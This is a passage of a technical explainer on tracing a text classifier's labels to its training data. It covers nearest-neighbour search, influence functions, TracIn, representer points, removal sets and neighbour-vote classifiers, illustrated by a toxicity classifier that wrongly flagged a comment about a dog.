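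Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran this kind of test on 50 texts from each of two datasets. They removed each text's nearest training examples, retrained BERT, and measured how much the probability of the original label fell. The table shows the results for Euclidean distance.

| Dataset | Examples removed | Fall, nearest removed | Fall, random removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
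| SST-2 | 500 | 0.540 | 0.021 |
| Language inference | 50 | 0.102 | 0.039 |
| Language inference | 500 | 0.266 | 0.029 |

On SST-2, removing the 50 nearest examples had no more effect than removing 50 at random, but removing 500 had a very large effect. The label depended on a wide neighbourhood of examples, and the few that a person would read were dispensable. "i am going to pee on you!" can therefore be described as typical of the training examples that may have led the classifier to label the dog comment toxic, but it would be wrong to call that one example the cause.

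New texts may also lie in a somewhat different region from the training texts. Zhou and Srikumar compared the distances between labels in the training set with those in the test set. In a small version of BERT, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.72 after fine-tuning to recognise parts of speech, and from 0.82 to 0.44 after fine-tuning to recognise the functions of prepositions. Distances between training texts are therefore only a rough guide to how a new text relates to them.

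### Searching for shared reasons

To find examples that better reflect what caused the label, some researchers change what the search compares. *NObSP* (2026) compares training examples by their contributions to the score of the predicted label. Two inputs are close if the network produced the label in a similar way. The method doesn't need the correct label, so it works on any new input.

*Where do Models go Wrong?* (Levin, Shu and colleagues, 2021) describes each error an image classifier makes by the parts of the network whose weights would most need to change to correct it. Errors with similar descriptions often had a recognisable common cause. In one group, the model had confused beagles with basset hounds in photographs that were taken from above or left out the legs, and leg length is a main difference between the breeds. When the researchers adjusted a few of the responsible parts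 to correct one image, they also corrected some of the images with similar descriptions. The method needs the correct label, and it compares held-out images with each other, so it can reveal a shared weakness but doesn't trace it to the training data. Whether it works as well for text classifiers is an open question.

### Neighbours in large language models

For left-to-right language models, the search normally uses the final layer's vector at the last token, because only that token receives information from the whole text. The search can cover only data that the investigator has, which usually means the fine-tuning examples. If the label came from prompting a commercial chatbot, the investigator has no training set to search.

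*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, including this kind of similarity. No method was best on every task. In one task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations. The attribution methods did much worse when the data also included examples in which the model politely refuses a toxic request, which resemble the unsafe examples but teach the opposite behaviour. Similarly, the nearest neighbours of a wrongly flagged comment could include texts that pushed the classifier towards the correct label, so their labels need as much attention as their wording.

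The choice of representation strongly affects which examples are retrieved. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 ways of ranking training examples on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some used the model's internal values, and others used separate embedding models, word overlap or gradients. Rankings of the same kind agreed moderately well, but agreement between kinds was low and depended on the task. This pattern held across models. When different kinds did agree, it was partly because of shared words and traces of the prompt format, so agreement between two searches is weak evidence that the neighbours explain the label. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that a full account may require several kinds of information.

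*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) combines a language model's internal values with gradients and also scores each word in the retrieved training texts. In a long document, these scores can identify the one false statement or trigger phrase that matters.

Two other methods train an embedding model so that closeness in its space predicts influence. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) does this for fine-tuning data but requires an additional training stage. *Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) trains a small model to reproduce gradient-based rankings, and this model scores training examples 35 times faster than computing the gradients on the original model. The nearest neighbours it finds are still approximations and can be only as good as the influence estimates it was trained on.

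## Estimating which training examples influenced the label

Nearest neighbours don't show whether the classifier would still have labelled the dog comment toxic if "i am going to pee on you!" had not been in its training data. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* retrieves training texts similar to a language model's output but explicitly does not claim that they influenced it. To test the training comment's influence directly, an investigator would delete it, retrain the classifier and see how far the dog comment's probability of "toxic" falls. Researchers call this leave-one-out retraining and use it as the standard for judging faster estimates.

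### What leave-one-out retraining can show

Testing every comment in a training set of 160,000 would take 160,000 training runs, and one run per comment would not be enough. Changing only the random seed changed Laya's answer on 9.5% of its test texts, and removing one example usually has a much smaller effect than that. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) measured this with a small network trained on data about concrete. The outputs varied so much between runs that the correlation between predicted and measured effects was close to zero. A clear relation appeared only after averaging over many runs. For a small GPT-2 model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 seeds to test the removal of just 50 examples, which took 2,550 training runs.

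Leave-one-out retraining also misses examples that matter only together. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) points out that if the data contain copies of an example, deleting one will probably change nothing, even though the copies jointly had a large effect. Many researchers therefore remove groups of examples. In a common test described in *Better Hessians Matter* (2025), researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain several times on each, and check whether a method ranks the subsets in the same order as the measured results.

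### Influence functions

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a technique from statistics to estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example. The technique starts from the loss, the quantity that training reduces. For a classifier, the loss is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. The gradient here is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the model's weights, rather than the embeddings used for word scores.

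When training has reached a minimum, the gradients of all the training examples cancel out. Removing one example upsets the balance, and the weights would settle somewhere else. The method estimates this shift with a single step and then calculates how the shift would change the loss on the text in question:

influence(z, t) = ∇L(t)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is the training example, t is the text, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. H is the Hessian, a matrix of the loss's second derivatives averaged over the training data, which describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change. Dividing the result by the number of training examples gives an estimate of how much the loss on t would rise if z were removed.

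The Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples. Suppose a model has two weights and a diagonal Hessian with entries 4 and 0.25. The text's gradient is (1, 1), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1). The dot product with the text's gradient is 1 for both examples, but with the inverse Hessian included, their scores are 0.25 and 4. The second example has 16 times the influence because changing the second weight raises the loss on the rest of the data much less.

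For an unexpected label, the investigator has to choose which label to use in the loss on t. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the predicted label, so a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the classifier's confidence in that label. For the dog comment, the predicted label is "toxic". If the software uses the reference label, "non-toxic", every score changes sign, and the comments that appear to have supported the "toxic" label are the ones that opposed it.

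Koh and Liang used the method to trace an error they had caused themselves. They trained a logistic regression model on about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital, after removing most of the children who had not been readmitted. Three of the four remaining children had been readmitted, and the model misclassified many children in the test set. The problem wasn't obvious from the model's weights, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one for being a child. But the four children in the training set had 30 to 40 times as much influence on the prediction for one misclassified child as any other patient did.

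How well the estimates match retraining depends on the model. In Koh and Liang's tests on handwritten digits, they matched closely for logistic regression. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between estimated and measured changes was 0.86 across the 100 most influential examples. But retraining in that test started from the already trained weights, which probably avoided much of the variation between runs. BERT has about 40,000 times as many weights. The formula also assumes that the model was trained to a minimum, and developers rarely train models like BERT that far.

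BERT's full Hessian would take up about 12 petabytes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues therefore approximated its effect, and found that the calculation became less stable as they included more layers. The calculation took less than 0.01 seconds per text with the classification head alone and about five minutes with the top five layers, but the two rankings of the training examples were highly correlated. The head is therefore a sensible place to start, although this comparison doesn't show how a calculation over all twelve layers would rank the examples.

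### Gradient products and TracIn

A simpler method leaves out the Hessian and takes the dot product of the two gradients. If the model takes one training step on example z with learning rate η, the loss on t falls by about η ∇L(z) · ∇L(t). The dot product therefore estimates how much a step on z helps the model give t its label.

TracIn, introduced by Pruthi and colleagues, adds up these effects over training. In its ideal form, the model trains on one example at a time, and the researcher measures how much each step changes the loss on t. Suppose the probability of "toxic" for the dog comment rises from 0.5 to 0.82 during training. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.20, and the contributions of all the training examples add up to exactly that fall.

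This ideal form is impractical because nobody knows during training which text will later need an explanation. The practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training:

TracIn(z, t) = Σₖ ηₖ ∇L(z; θₖ) · ∇L(t; θₖ)

Here θₖ are the weights at checkpoint k, and ηₖ is the learning rate at that stage. Training examples with positive scores are called proponents, and those with negative scores opponents. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that the ideal version almost always gives two identical examples different scores because the model trains on them at different moments. The checkpoint version also removes this oddity, giving both examples the same score.

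The best checkpoints for TracIn come from periods when the loss is falling steadily. After training has converged, the gradients are tiny and add little. In one of Pruthi and colleagues' tests, a single checkpoint from the middle of training matched the step-by-step calculation better than the last one did. But someone who has downloaded a finished classifier usually has only the last checkpoint, so TracIn becomes the dot product of two gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) notes that researchers often use only the last checkpoint anyway, to save computation.

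Opponents can reveal which texts made a label harder to learn. Pruthi and colleagues trained a simple text model to sort Wikipedia summaries into 14 categories and examined the entry for Manuel Azaña, a Spanish president. The model correctly labelled him an office holder. The three strongest opponents were labelled as artists: a Polish poet and an American pop singer who were also politicians, and an Irish musician whose father was a politician. When the model labels a text wrongly, the opponents of the predicted label may include the examples that should have prevented the error. To get a clear pattern, the researchers first had to remove the training examples that the model misclassified, because these ranked high for many unrelated texts.

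### Representer points

Representer points combine influence with similarity. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, proved that under certain conditions a label's score is a sum with one term for each training example:

score(t) = Σᵢ αᵢ (fᵢ · fₜ)

Here fᵢ and fₜ are the representations of training example i and of the text, and their dot product measures similarity. The weight αᵢ depends on how badly the model fits example i. For the "toxic" score, it is proportional to the example's label (1 for toxic, 0 for non-toxic) minus the model's probability that the example is toxic. A toxic training comment with a probability of 0.6 has a weight proportional to 0.4, and one with a probability of 0.99 has a weight proportional to 0.01. Non-toxic comments have negative weights, so they lower the score if their dot product with the text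 is positive.

Negative terms can help explain errors. When an image model misclassified an antelope as a deer, Yeh and colleagues looked at the training images that had lowered the score for antelope. Many showed antelopes with another animal and were labelled as that animal.

The proof requires a classification head trained with a penalty on large weights until its gradient is zero. Most classifiers don't meet these conditions, so the investigator has to fit a new head that reproduces the old one's outputs. For one image model, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. Pruthi and colleagues object that the altered model's explanations may not be faithful to the original, and that it is unclear how to extend the method to influence through the lower layers.

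### Why the same examples keep coming back

Dot products favour training examples with large gradients. If a text has the gradient (1, 1) and training examples A and B have the gradients (10, 0) and (1, 1), the dot product is 10 for A and 2 for B, so A ranks first even though B's gradient is identical to the text's. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of both gradients, which gives 10/(10 × 1.41) = 0.71 for A and 2/(1.41 × 1.41) = 1 for B, so B ranks first.

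Examples that the model fits badly have large gradients. In a two-label classifier, the gradient for the head is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the training example's own label. An example with p = 0.1 has 90 times the gradient of one with p = 0.99, if their representations are equally large. Mislabelled and very unusual examples therefore rank near the top for many different texts.

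*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) measured how often the same training images appear among the most influential. For each of 10,000 test images, it listed the five training images with the highest positive influence. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places, and the model gave these images' own labels an average probability of 0.511. Dividing each influence score by how much the training image changes the whole model raised the number of different images to about 26,430 and the average probability to 0.928.

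A high score for a badly fitted example may still be accurate. One mislabelled comment can shift the weights enough to affect many labels, including the unexpected one, so anyone repairing the training data should look at it. But it does little to explain why the dog comment in particular was labelled toxic. Cosine and relative scores are better suited to that question, though they don't estimate how much removing an example would change the prediction. It is therefore useful to make one list ranked by the original scores and another ranked by cosine or relative scores.

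### Gradient methods compared with neighbours

Hanawa and colleagues tested gradient methods the same way as the similarity measures. With every gradient method, the ranking of training examples changed, as it should, when an untrained model replaced the trained one. The table gives the results of the other two tests, with one similarity measure for comparison.

| Method | Same label | Same original class |
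|---|---|---|
| Cosine of last-layer representations | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Influence functions | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Dot product of gradients | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Cosine of gradients | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The cosine of gradients did best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it for explaining a label by similar examples. But the tests in the table measure plausibility. An example with a different label may have influenced the prediction even if it looks like a poor explanation. Koh and Liang, for example, found that photographs of dogs were among the training images that most helped an image model recognise a fish. The low figures for influence functions therefore don't show that the method is wrong about the effects of removal. None of the models in the table's tests was a transformer.

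Gradient cosines succeed partly for a mathematical reason. Hanawa and colleagues show that, for a linear classifier, the cosine of two gradients is the cosine of the two representations multiplied by the cosine of the two errors, where an error is the gap between the predicted probabilities and the label. With only two labels, the cosine of the errors is always +1 if the labels match and −1 if they differ. So if an investigator uses only the head's gradients, ignores its constant terms, and compares only training examples with the predicted label, gradient cosines rank those examples in the same order as a nearest-neighbour search by cosine on the representations. The gradients add information only if there are more than two labels or if the calculation includes lower layers.

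Pezeshkpour and colleagues also ran their removal and word-overlap tests on gradient methods, using the gradients of BERT's head. The table shows how much the probability of the original label fell after they removed the top 50 or 500 training examples and retrained. The last column gives the word overlap in the top training example for sentence pairs that BERT had wrongly labelled "entailment".

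| Method | Sentiment, 50 removed | Sentiment, 500 removed | Inference, 50 removed | Inference, 500 removed | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.029 | 0.40 |
| Euclidean neighbours | 0.028 | 0.540 | 0.102 | 0.266 | 0.56 |
| Cosine neighbours | 0.072 | 0.430 | 0.088 | 0.306 | 0.56 |
| Influence functions | 0.054 | 0.526 | 0.042 | 0.407 | 0.43 |
| Relative influence | 0.071 | 0.537 | 0.068 | 0.347 | 0.55 |
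| Dot product of gradients | 0.058 | 0.516 | 0.022 | 0.446 | 0.43 |
| Cosine of gradients | 0.082 | 0.528 | 0.030 | 0.279 | 0.55 |
| Representer points | 0.114 | 0.490 | 0.002 | 0.230 | 0.43 |

For sentiment, removing 500 Euclidean neighbours had as much effect as removing 500 examples chosen by influence functions, and neighbours are much faster to find. For inference, neighbours had the larger effect when 50 examples were removed, but influence functions and the dot product of gradients were clearly ahead at 500. The results for random removal had a standard deviation of about 0.02, so many of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

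Different methods did best in the word-overlap column. Influence functions and gradient dot products did well when 500 inference examples were removed, but the examples they ranked first had hardly more word overlap than random ones. Neighbours and the normalised gradient methods revealed the shortcut, so they are better choices for an investigator looking for the pattern behind an error, even if another method is better at finding 500 examples whose removal changes the prediction.

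### How rankings can differ and still work equally well

Pezeshkpour and colleagues found only a modest correlation between rankings by similarity and rankings by gradients, even though the two kinds often did about equally well. The algebra for two labels suggests this is partly because a gradient cosine reverses the sign of the similarity for every training example with the other label. That rearranges much of the full ranking but leaves the order among examples with the predicted label unchanged. Redundancy is another likely reason. If several thousand reviews have the same effect on the model, two methods can choose different sets of 500 with similar results.

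Schoenegger and Roth compared methods on newer language models and found even less agreement. They ranked 1,000 random training documents for each combination of model and task, and the rankings by gradients had a negligible correlation with those from separate embedding models.

Schoenegger and Roth suggest that methods with different full rankings may still rank two given documents in the same order, and that this could explain why the methods perform similarly in practical tests. To check this, they drew pairs of documents and tried to predict which document one method ranked higher from another method's scores. Most combinations of methods did better than chance, but accuracy was consistently above 0.75 only for methods of the same kind. The only combination of different kinds to exceed 0.65 was word overlap with embedding models.

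This only weakly supports the suggestion, particularly for gradients and similarity. The predictor could also reverse a method's order separately for each text, so consistent disagreement counted as support along with agreement. Schoenegger and Roth leave the explanation as a hypothesis for future work. They studied text generation, so simple classifiers may behave differently. For now, an investigator can't assume that a fast similarity search will return the examples that an influence calculation would rank highest.

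Tests on other tasks also give conflicting results. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a standard keyword search method, does better than gradient methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

### Testing influence on models trained without the data

A stricter test starts from training data known to matter. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) removed every training sentence their filters identified as having a particular grammatical feature, such as a reflexive pronoun, and trained a second GPT-2-type model on the rest. They kept the test sentences that only the full model handled correctly, since the removed sentences had apparently taught it to handle these. Then they checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential were among those removed.

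In the largest model, this share was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 51% for two other features, and only 30% for reflexive pronouns. For facts such as a country's capital, it was at most 35%. BM25 reached 100% on reflexive pronouns because they are easy to find by their wording. Of the three gradient methods, K-FAC, a way of approximating the Hessian, gave the best results for grammar, and plain gradient similarity was consistently the weakest.

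The other highly ranked sentences were often indirectly relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connects, such as Paris but not France. As a side effect, normalisation also ranked very short fragments with a single name high, because scaling their gradients gave that name more weight. The study used one seed per model and did not test classifiers, so its percentages are only a rough guide for a toxicity label.

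To calculate the shares of removed sentences, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked the training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on a nearly identical incorrect one, which removes effects common to both. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave fairly similar results for facts and two of the grammatical features, but for reflexive pronouns and one other feature, the method worked only with the subtraction. An investigator who has found an edit that flips the label can do the same. For the dog comment, they would calculate each training example's influence on "toxic" for the original and for the version with "urinate", and rank the examples by the difference. Nobody appears to have tested this on text classifiers, but it focuses the search on the one word that changed.

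### Finding examples whose removal would flip the label

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, searched for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would change a predicted label. Their method estimates how much removing each example would change the probability, sorts the examples by this estimate, and adds up the changes until they would move the probability across the threshold between the labels. An improved version updates the weights as if those examples were gone, recalculates the estimates and looks for a smaller set among them. The researchers then removed the set and retrained the model to check whether the label flipped. The table shows the results for logistic regression on BERT's representations.

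| Task | Texts with a set found | Texts whose label flipped | Average size of set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 79% | 72% | 303 |
| Tweet sentiment | 90% | 68% | 569 |
| Emotion | 83% | 71% | 327 |
| Hate speech | 53% | 44% | 239 |
| Essay grades | 9% | 8% | 135 |

Some sets of training examples were much smaller than average. One favourable review said that a film managed to "transcend the sex drugs and show tunes plot", but the model labelled it negative. According to the method, removing a single training example would have reversed the label: a negative review that called another film "an overstylized pureed melange of sex psychology drugs and philosophy". The two reviews have little in common except a few words, which is a good reason to think the label was unjustified. Removing any one of several different sets might flip a text's label, so the set that the method finds is not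 the only possible cause.

These results come from a simple model on top of fixed representations, for which influence estimates work well. When developers fine-tune all of BERT, removing examples also changes the representations, and the estimates may be much less accurate. The estimates are still useful for choosing which examples to remove before retraining the model to test their influence. For the dog comment, the investigator could remove all the toxic training comments that contain "pee" and retrain with several seeds, then do the same with an equal number of random toxic comments removed instead. If the probability of "toxic" falls clearly further in the first case, the "pee" comments together influenced the label, even if no single one would have changed it.

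## Letting the nearest neighbours decide the label

An investigator can only estimate which training comments led BERT to label the dog comment toxic, because the classification head doesn't look up training comments when it picks a label. A developer can keep the transformer, which turns each text into a representation, and replace the head with a vote among the training examples whose representations are nearest to the new text's. If three of the five nearest comments are toxic, the label is "toxic".

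Those five comments decide the label by vote, so there is no need to test whether they influenced it. But this is a new classifier, so its accuracy needs checking, and the neighbours explain only its labels, which may differ from those of the classifier it replaced.

### From images to text

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) applies the idea to every layer of an image classifier. For a new image, the method finds the 75 nearest training images at each layer and counts, for each possible label, how many of these neighbours have a different label. It compares each count with the counts for several hundred held-out images, computed using their correct labels. If 600 of 750 held-out images have a count at least as high, the label scores 0.8. The method predicts the label with the highest score. This score, called credibility, measures how well the training data support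 the prediction.

Accuracy changed by at most 0.3 percentage points on three image datasets. For distorted images and images of unfamiliar classes, credibility was below 10%, while the ordinary network's confidence was 20–50%. Low credibility may therefore indicate that an input is unlike the training data.

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber tested the method on six text tasks with two kinds of network older than the transformer in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors* (2018). Accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points. For each training text, they stored the network's predicted label instead of the reference label. This keeps the vote close to the original network's predictions but hides any reference label that differs from them.

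Wallace and colleagues also used the vote to score words, removing each word in turn and measuring how far the share of neighbours with the predicted label fell. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, from which SST-2 is derived, this highlighted an average of 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 for confidence-based occlusion. The shorter list is easier to read, but the method may highlight nothing in a review that praises a film in several ways, because the remaining praise can keep the vote the same when any one word is removed.

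### What the vote does to accuracy

Su, Li and Lease (*Wrapper Boxes*, 2023) simplified the design and applied it to transformers. They fine-tuned a transformer as usual, averaged its last layer's output over all the tokens, and chose the most common label among the five nearest training examples. A person can read five examples, but 75 neighbours at each of BERT's twelve layers would make 900.

They tested this on two datasets. ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, written by the language model GPT-3 and rated for toxicity by people. E-SNLI adds written explanations to the sentence pairs of SNLI. The table gives the results for DeBERTa-large. For ToxiGen, precision is the share of texts labelled toxic that are toxic, and recall is the share of toxic texts that the classifier labels toxic. For E-SNLI, both are averages over the three labels.

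| Data | Measure | Original head | Change with five neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Accuracy | 82.77% | +0.96 points |
| ToxiGen | Precision | 70.47% | +5.02 points |
| ToxiGen | Recall | 73.94% | −5.63 points |
| E-SNLI | Accuracy | 91.75% | −0.77 points |
| E-SNLI | Precision | 91.84% | −0.84 points |
| E-SNLI | Recall | 91.76% | −0.79 points |

The ToxiGen percentages come from a test set of 940 statements, 284 of them toxic. The original head caught 210 of the toxic statements and wrongly labelled 88 harmless ones toxic. The vote caught 194 and wrongly labelled 63. The vote would therefore suit a service whose main aim is to avoid errors like the one on the dog comment, but not one that must miss as little abuse as possible.

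Su and colleagues report a p-value of 0.007 for the loss of recall, but their formula gives that value only if the sample is all 940 statements. Recall concerns only the 284 toxic ones, and with that sample size the formula gives about 0.14, so the loss is less certain than the reported value suggests. A test that compared the two classifiers statement by statement would be more informative. A linear classifier on the same averaged representations lost more recall, 9.86 points, so the vote may not be the cause.

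With larger language models, the vote seemed to bring large gains. Llama 2, with seven billion weights, labelled 61% of the ToxiGen statements correctly when prompted for the label, and 82% when a neighbour vote on its representations decided it. But the vote used thousands of labelled examples, while the prompt included none. Su and colleagues also had to pass the representations through a logistic regression first and search for neighbours among its output scores. With two labels, each output amounts to a single number, so the "nearest" examples are those that the regression scored about equally toxic, and they may have nothing else in common.

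### Examples used and examples shown

An explanation by neighbours is complete only if it shows every example that voted. Su and colleagues describe three options, each with a drawback. A classifier can use many examples and show them all, which may overwhelm the reader. It can use many and show only a few, which leaves out part of the reason for the label. Or it can use only a few and show them all, which may lower accuracy. In early experiments, results were similar for every odd k (the number of neighbours) from 1 to 9, so using a small k seems to make little difference to results on these tasks.

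Other simple classifiers make the trade-off much harder. Su and colleagues also grouped the training examples into one cluster per label and gave each new text the label of the nearest cluster centre. On ToxiGen with DeBERTa-large, this was only 0.53 points less accurate than the original head. However, a complete explanation would have to show every statement in the cluster, and one of the two clusters contained 5,180 statements.

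An explanation that leaves out some of the neighbours that voted can be confusing. One ToxiGen statement said that the government should not provide services for people who cannot help themselves. Its reference label was "harmful", but the five neighbours voted "benign". The nearest neighbour, a very similar statement about society's obligations, was labelled "harmful", so a reader who saw only that example would expect the opposite prediction. Su and colleagues suggest choosing the nearest examples whose majority matches the prediction, but in this case that would play down the best evidence that the prediction was wrong. Showing all five neighbours is better when there are so few.

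Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* that a vote with two labels and an odd k depends on a single comparison. With k = 5, "toxic" wins exactly when the third-nearest toxic example is closer than the third-nearest non-toxic one. The losing label's third example is never among the five voters, but its distance shows how close the decision was.

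### Which examples would have to go

When the nearest neighbours' vote decides the label, an investigator can work out which stored examples would have to be removed to change it. Suppose k = 3 and the four nearest training comments, in order of distance, are toxic, toxic, non-toxic and non-toxic. The first three vote two to one for "toxic". If the investigator removes the nearest comment, the fourth is counted instead, and the vote becomes two to one for "non-toxic".

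The general procedure is to remove the nearest example with the predicted label, let the next neighbour move up, count the votes again, and repeat until the label changes. With two labels, the order of the neighbours determines how many removals this takes. Let q = (k + 1)/2 be the number of votes needed to win, and let c be the number of examples with the predicted label that are closer than the q-th nearest example with the other label. The label changes after c − q + 1 removals, the fewest possible. In the example, q = 2 and c = 2, so one removal is enough. Removing the second toxic comment instead of the first would have the same effect.

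Su and colleagues compared this procedure with the simple and improved versions of the method that Yang and colleagues designed for linear classifiers. All the classifiers in the table use representations from DeBERTa-large. The median covers only the sets whose removal actually flipped the label.

| Classifier and method | ToxiGen, labels flipped | ToxiGen, median set | E-SNLI, labels flipped | E-SNLI, median set |
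|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five neighbours | 100% | 211 | 100% | 77.5 |
| Nearest cluster centre | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 140,523 |
| Decision tree | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 89 |
| Linear, simple version | 27.13% | 51 | 0.39% | 76,446.5 |
| Linear, improved version | 26.49% | 33 | 0.11% | 2 |

The perfect result for neighbours is largely due to the procedure, which keeps removing examples until the label changes. The medians are not directly comparable, since 33 is the median for only the quarter of ToxiGen statements on which the linear method succeeded, while 211 is the median for all of them. The linear method was also at a disadvantage on E-SNLI, which has three labels, because Yang and colleagues designed it for two. The vote's clearest advantage is speed. It found a set for one E-SNLI pair in less than a second, while the simple linear version took three minutes and the improved one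 took 15.

By the formula, a median of 211 means that a typical ToxiGen statement had 213 training examples with the predicted label that were closer than the third-nearest example with the other label. The five examples shown decided the label, but without them the next five would have produced the same one. This matches the removal tests on SST-2, where the 50 nearest examples were dispensable but the nearest 500 were not.

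Yang and colleagues proposed using such sets to contest a decision. A student who received a poor grade from an automatic system could argue that the few essays responsible had the wrong grades or were irrelevant. That is realistic with one or two essays, but hardly with 211. The size of the set can also show that a label is fragile when the model's confidence does not. Yang and colleagues found many texts that their model labelled confidently even though removing a small set would have reversed the label.

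### Consulting the neighbours only when the classifier is unsure

A developer can also keep the classification head and use the neighbours' vote as a fallback. Rajani and colleagues accepted the head's label if its confidence was above a threshold and otherwise used the distance-weighted vote. They chose the threshold separately for each model and dataset, using validation data.

| Data | BERT | BERT with fallback | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with fallback |
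|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, small sample | 75.7% | 75.8% | 82.8% | 82.8% |
| SNLI, with edited copies | 70.5% | 71.0% | 76.8% | 77.3% |
| ANLI | 47.2% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 47.9% |
| HANS | 52.4% | 52.4% | 59.3% | 59.6% |

RoBERTa is a variant of BERT with a different training procedure. ANLI consists of language-inference examples that people wrote to fool existing models, and HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial cues such as word overlap. Only RoBERTa on ANLI improved much, with accuracy rising from 44.4% to 47.9%, or about 112 more correct labels in 3,200 test pairs. The confidence threshold there was 0.96, so the neighbours decided even cases in which RoBERTa was 90% confident, which is closer to replacing the classification head than to helping it with a few doubtful cases.

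In such a system, an investigator first needs to know whether the head or the neighbours produced the label. The head's confidence in the earlier dog comment was 0.82, so the neighbours would decide the label if the threshold were 0.95, and the head would decide it if the threshold were 0.74. If the head decided, any neighbours shown would again be only similar examples.

### How far the explanation is faithful

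Su and colleagues state that the nearest neighbours explain the new classifier, not the original one. The two can disagree more often than their accuracy suggests. On ToxiGen, the original head labelled 298 of the 940 statements toxic and the vote labelled 257, so they disagreed on at least 41, although their numbers of correct answers differed by only nine. Someone who adds a vote to an existing classifier to explain an old label should first check that the vote produces the same label. Even if it does, the head may have reached that label differently.

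The vote also doesn't explain why the dog comment lies near "i am going to pee on you!", because the distances still come from the transformer. Gradients of the vote don't help, because a count of votes changes in jumps. To avoid this problem, Bley and colleagues rewrite the vote as a small network that makes the same decisions, then use relevance propagation to score the input features. For a vote on top of a transformer, those features are the unnamed dimensions of the representation. An investigator would still have to trace the scores back to words, so it is simpler to edit the text and see how the neighbours change.

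The transformer keeps what it learned from an example even after that example is removed from the vote. Su and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa on all the training data and kept it fixed while they deleted examples. If an investigator deletes every stored comment with "pee", the transformer may still place the dog comment among insults, because it learned to do so from those comments. A flipping set therefore shows which stored examples the vote depends on, but not what the classifier would have done if it had never been trained on them.

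Answering that question requires retraining the whole network. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) describes such a test, which took up to 1,800 training runs to cover 100 test examples, several sizes of removed set and several random seeds. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) looks for training labels that would change a network's prediction if reversed, ranking the candidates and trying them in order. Its comparison leaves out four influence-function methods because they took too much computation, even though some of the datasets were small enough to try every single reversal.

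### Neighbours in content moderation

Recent moderation systems use retrieval mainly because a company can change the examples without retraining a model. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that TikTok runs alongside its classifier. When a harmful trend appears, staff or software choose typical "seed" videos, and the system acts on new videos that are similar enough to a seed. A reviewer can look at the seed that triggered the action.

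The retrieval system received 5% of the videos from each of 25 new trends as seeds, while the classifier had never seen these trends. On a measure that combines precision and recall, the retrieval system scored 0.96 and the classifier scored 0.35. This shows the value of adding examples quickly, not that similarity is generally better than classification. The company could respond to a new trend within one day instead of about five.

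*Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that labels a post by a vote among similar past cases. The system was built at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu and assigns one of four risk levels to posts about conflict between men and women. A language model first extracts the suspicious passages and the main claim from a post, and a general embedding model converts them into a representation. The system then retrieves the 16 nearest of 40,000 stored cases. A retrieved case counts towards the vote only if the post meets that case's own similarity threshold. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human reviewer.

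Lu and colleagues then changed the moderation policy, which gave new labels to 10,000 of their 50,000 posts. After they updated the stored cases, average precision over the four levels fell only from 84.6% to 82.9%. It fell from 77.2% to 65.1% for a fine-tuned language model, but that model apparently wasn't trained on the new labels. The gap might be much smaller if it had been.

This design partly avoids the problem of removed examples still influencing the transformer. The model that extracts the passages learned how to organise a post, not which risk level to assign, so a stored case's label exists only in the library and can be changed there. The extraction step is essential, however. In a test with safe and unsafe posts, precision for safe posts fell from 85.6% to 66.0% when the embedding model received the original post instead. The library also needs care, because many near-identical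 cases with the same wrong label can outvote better precedents.

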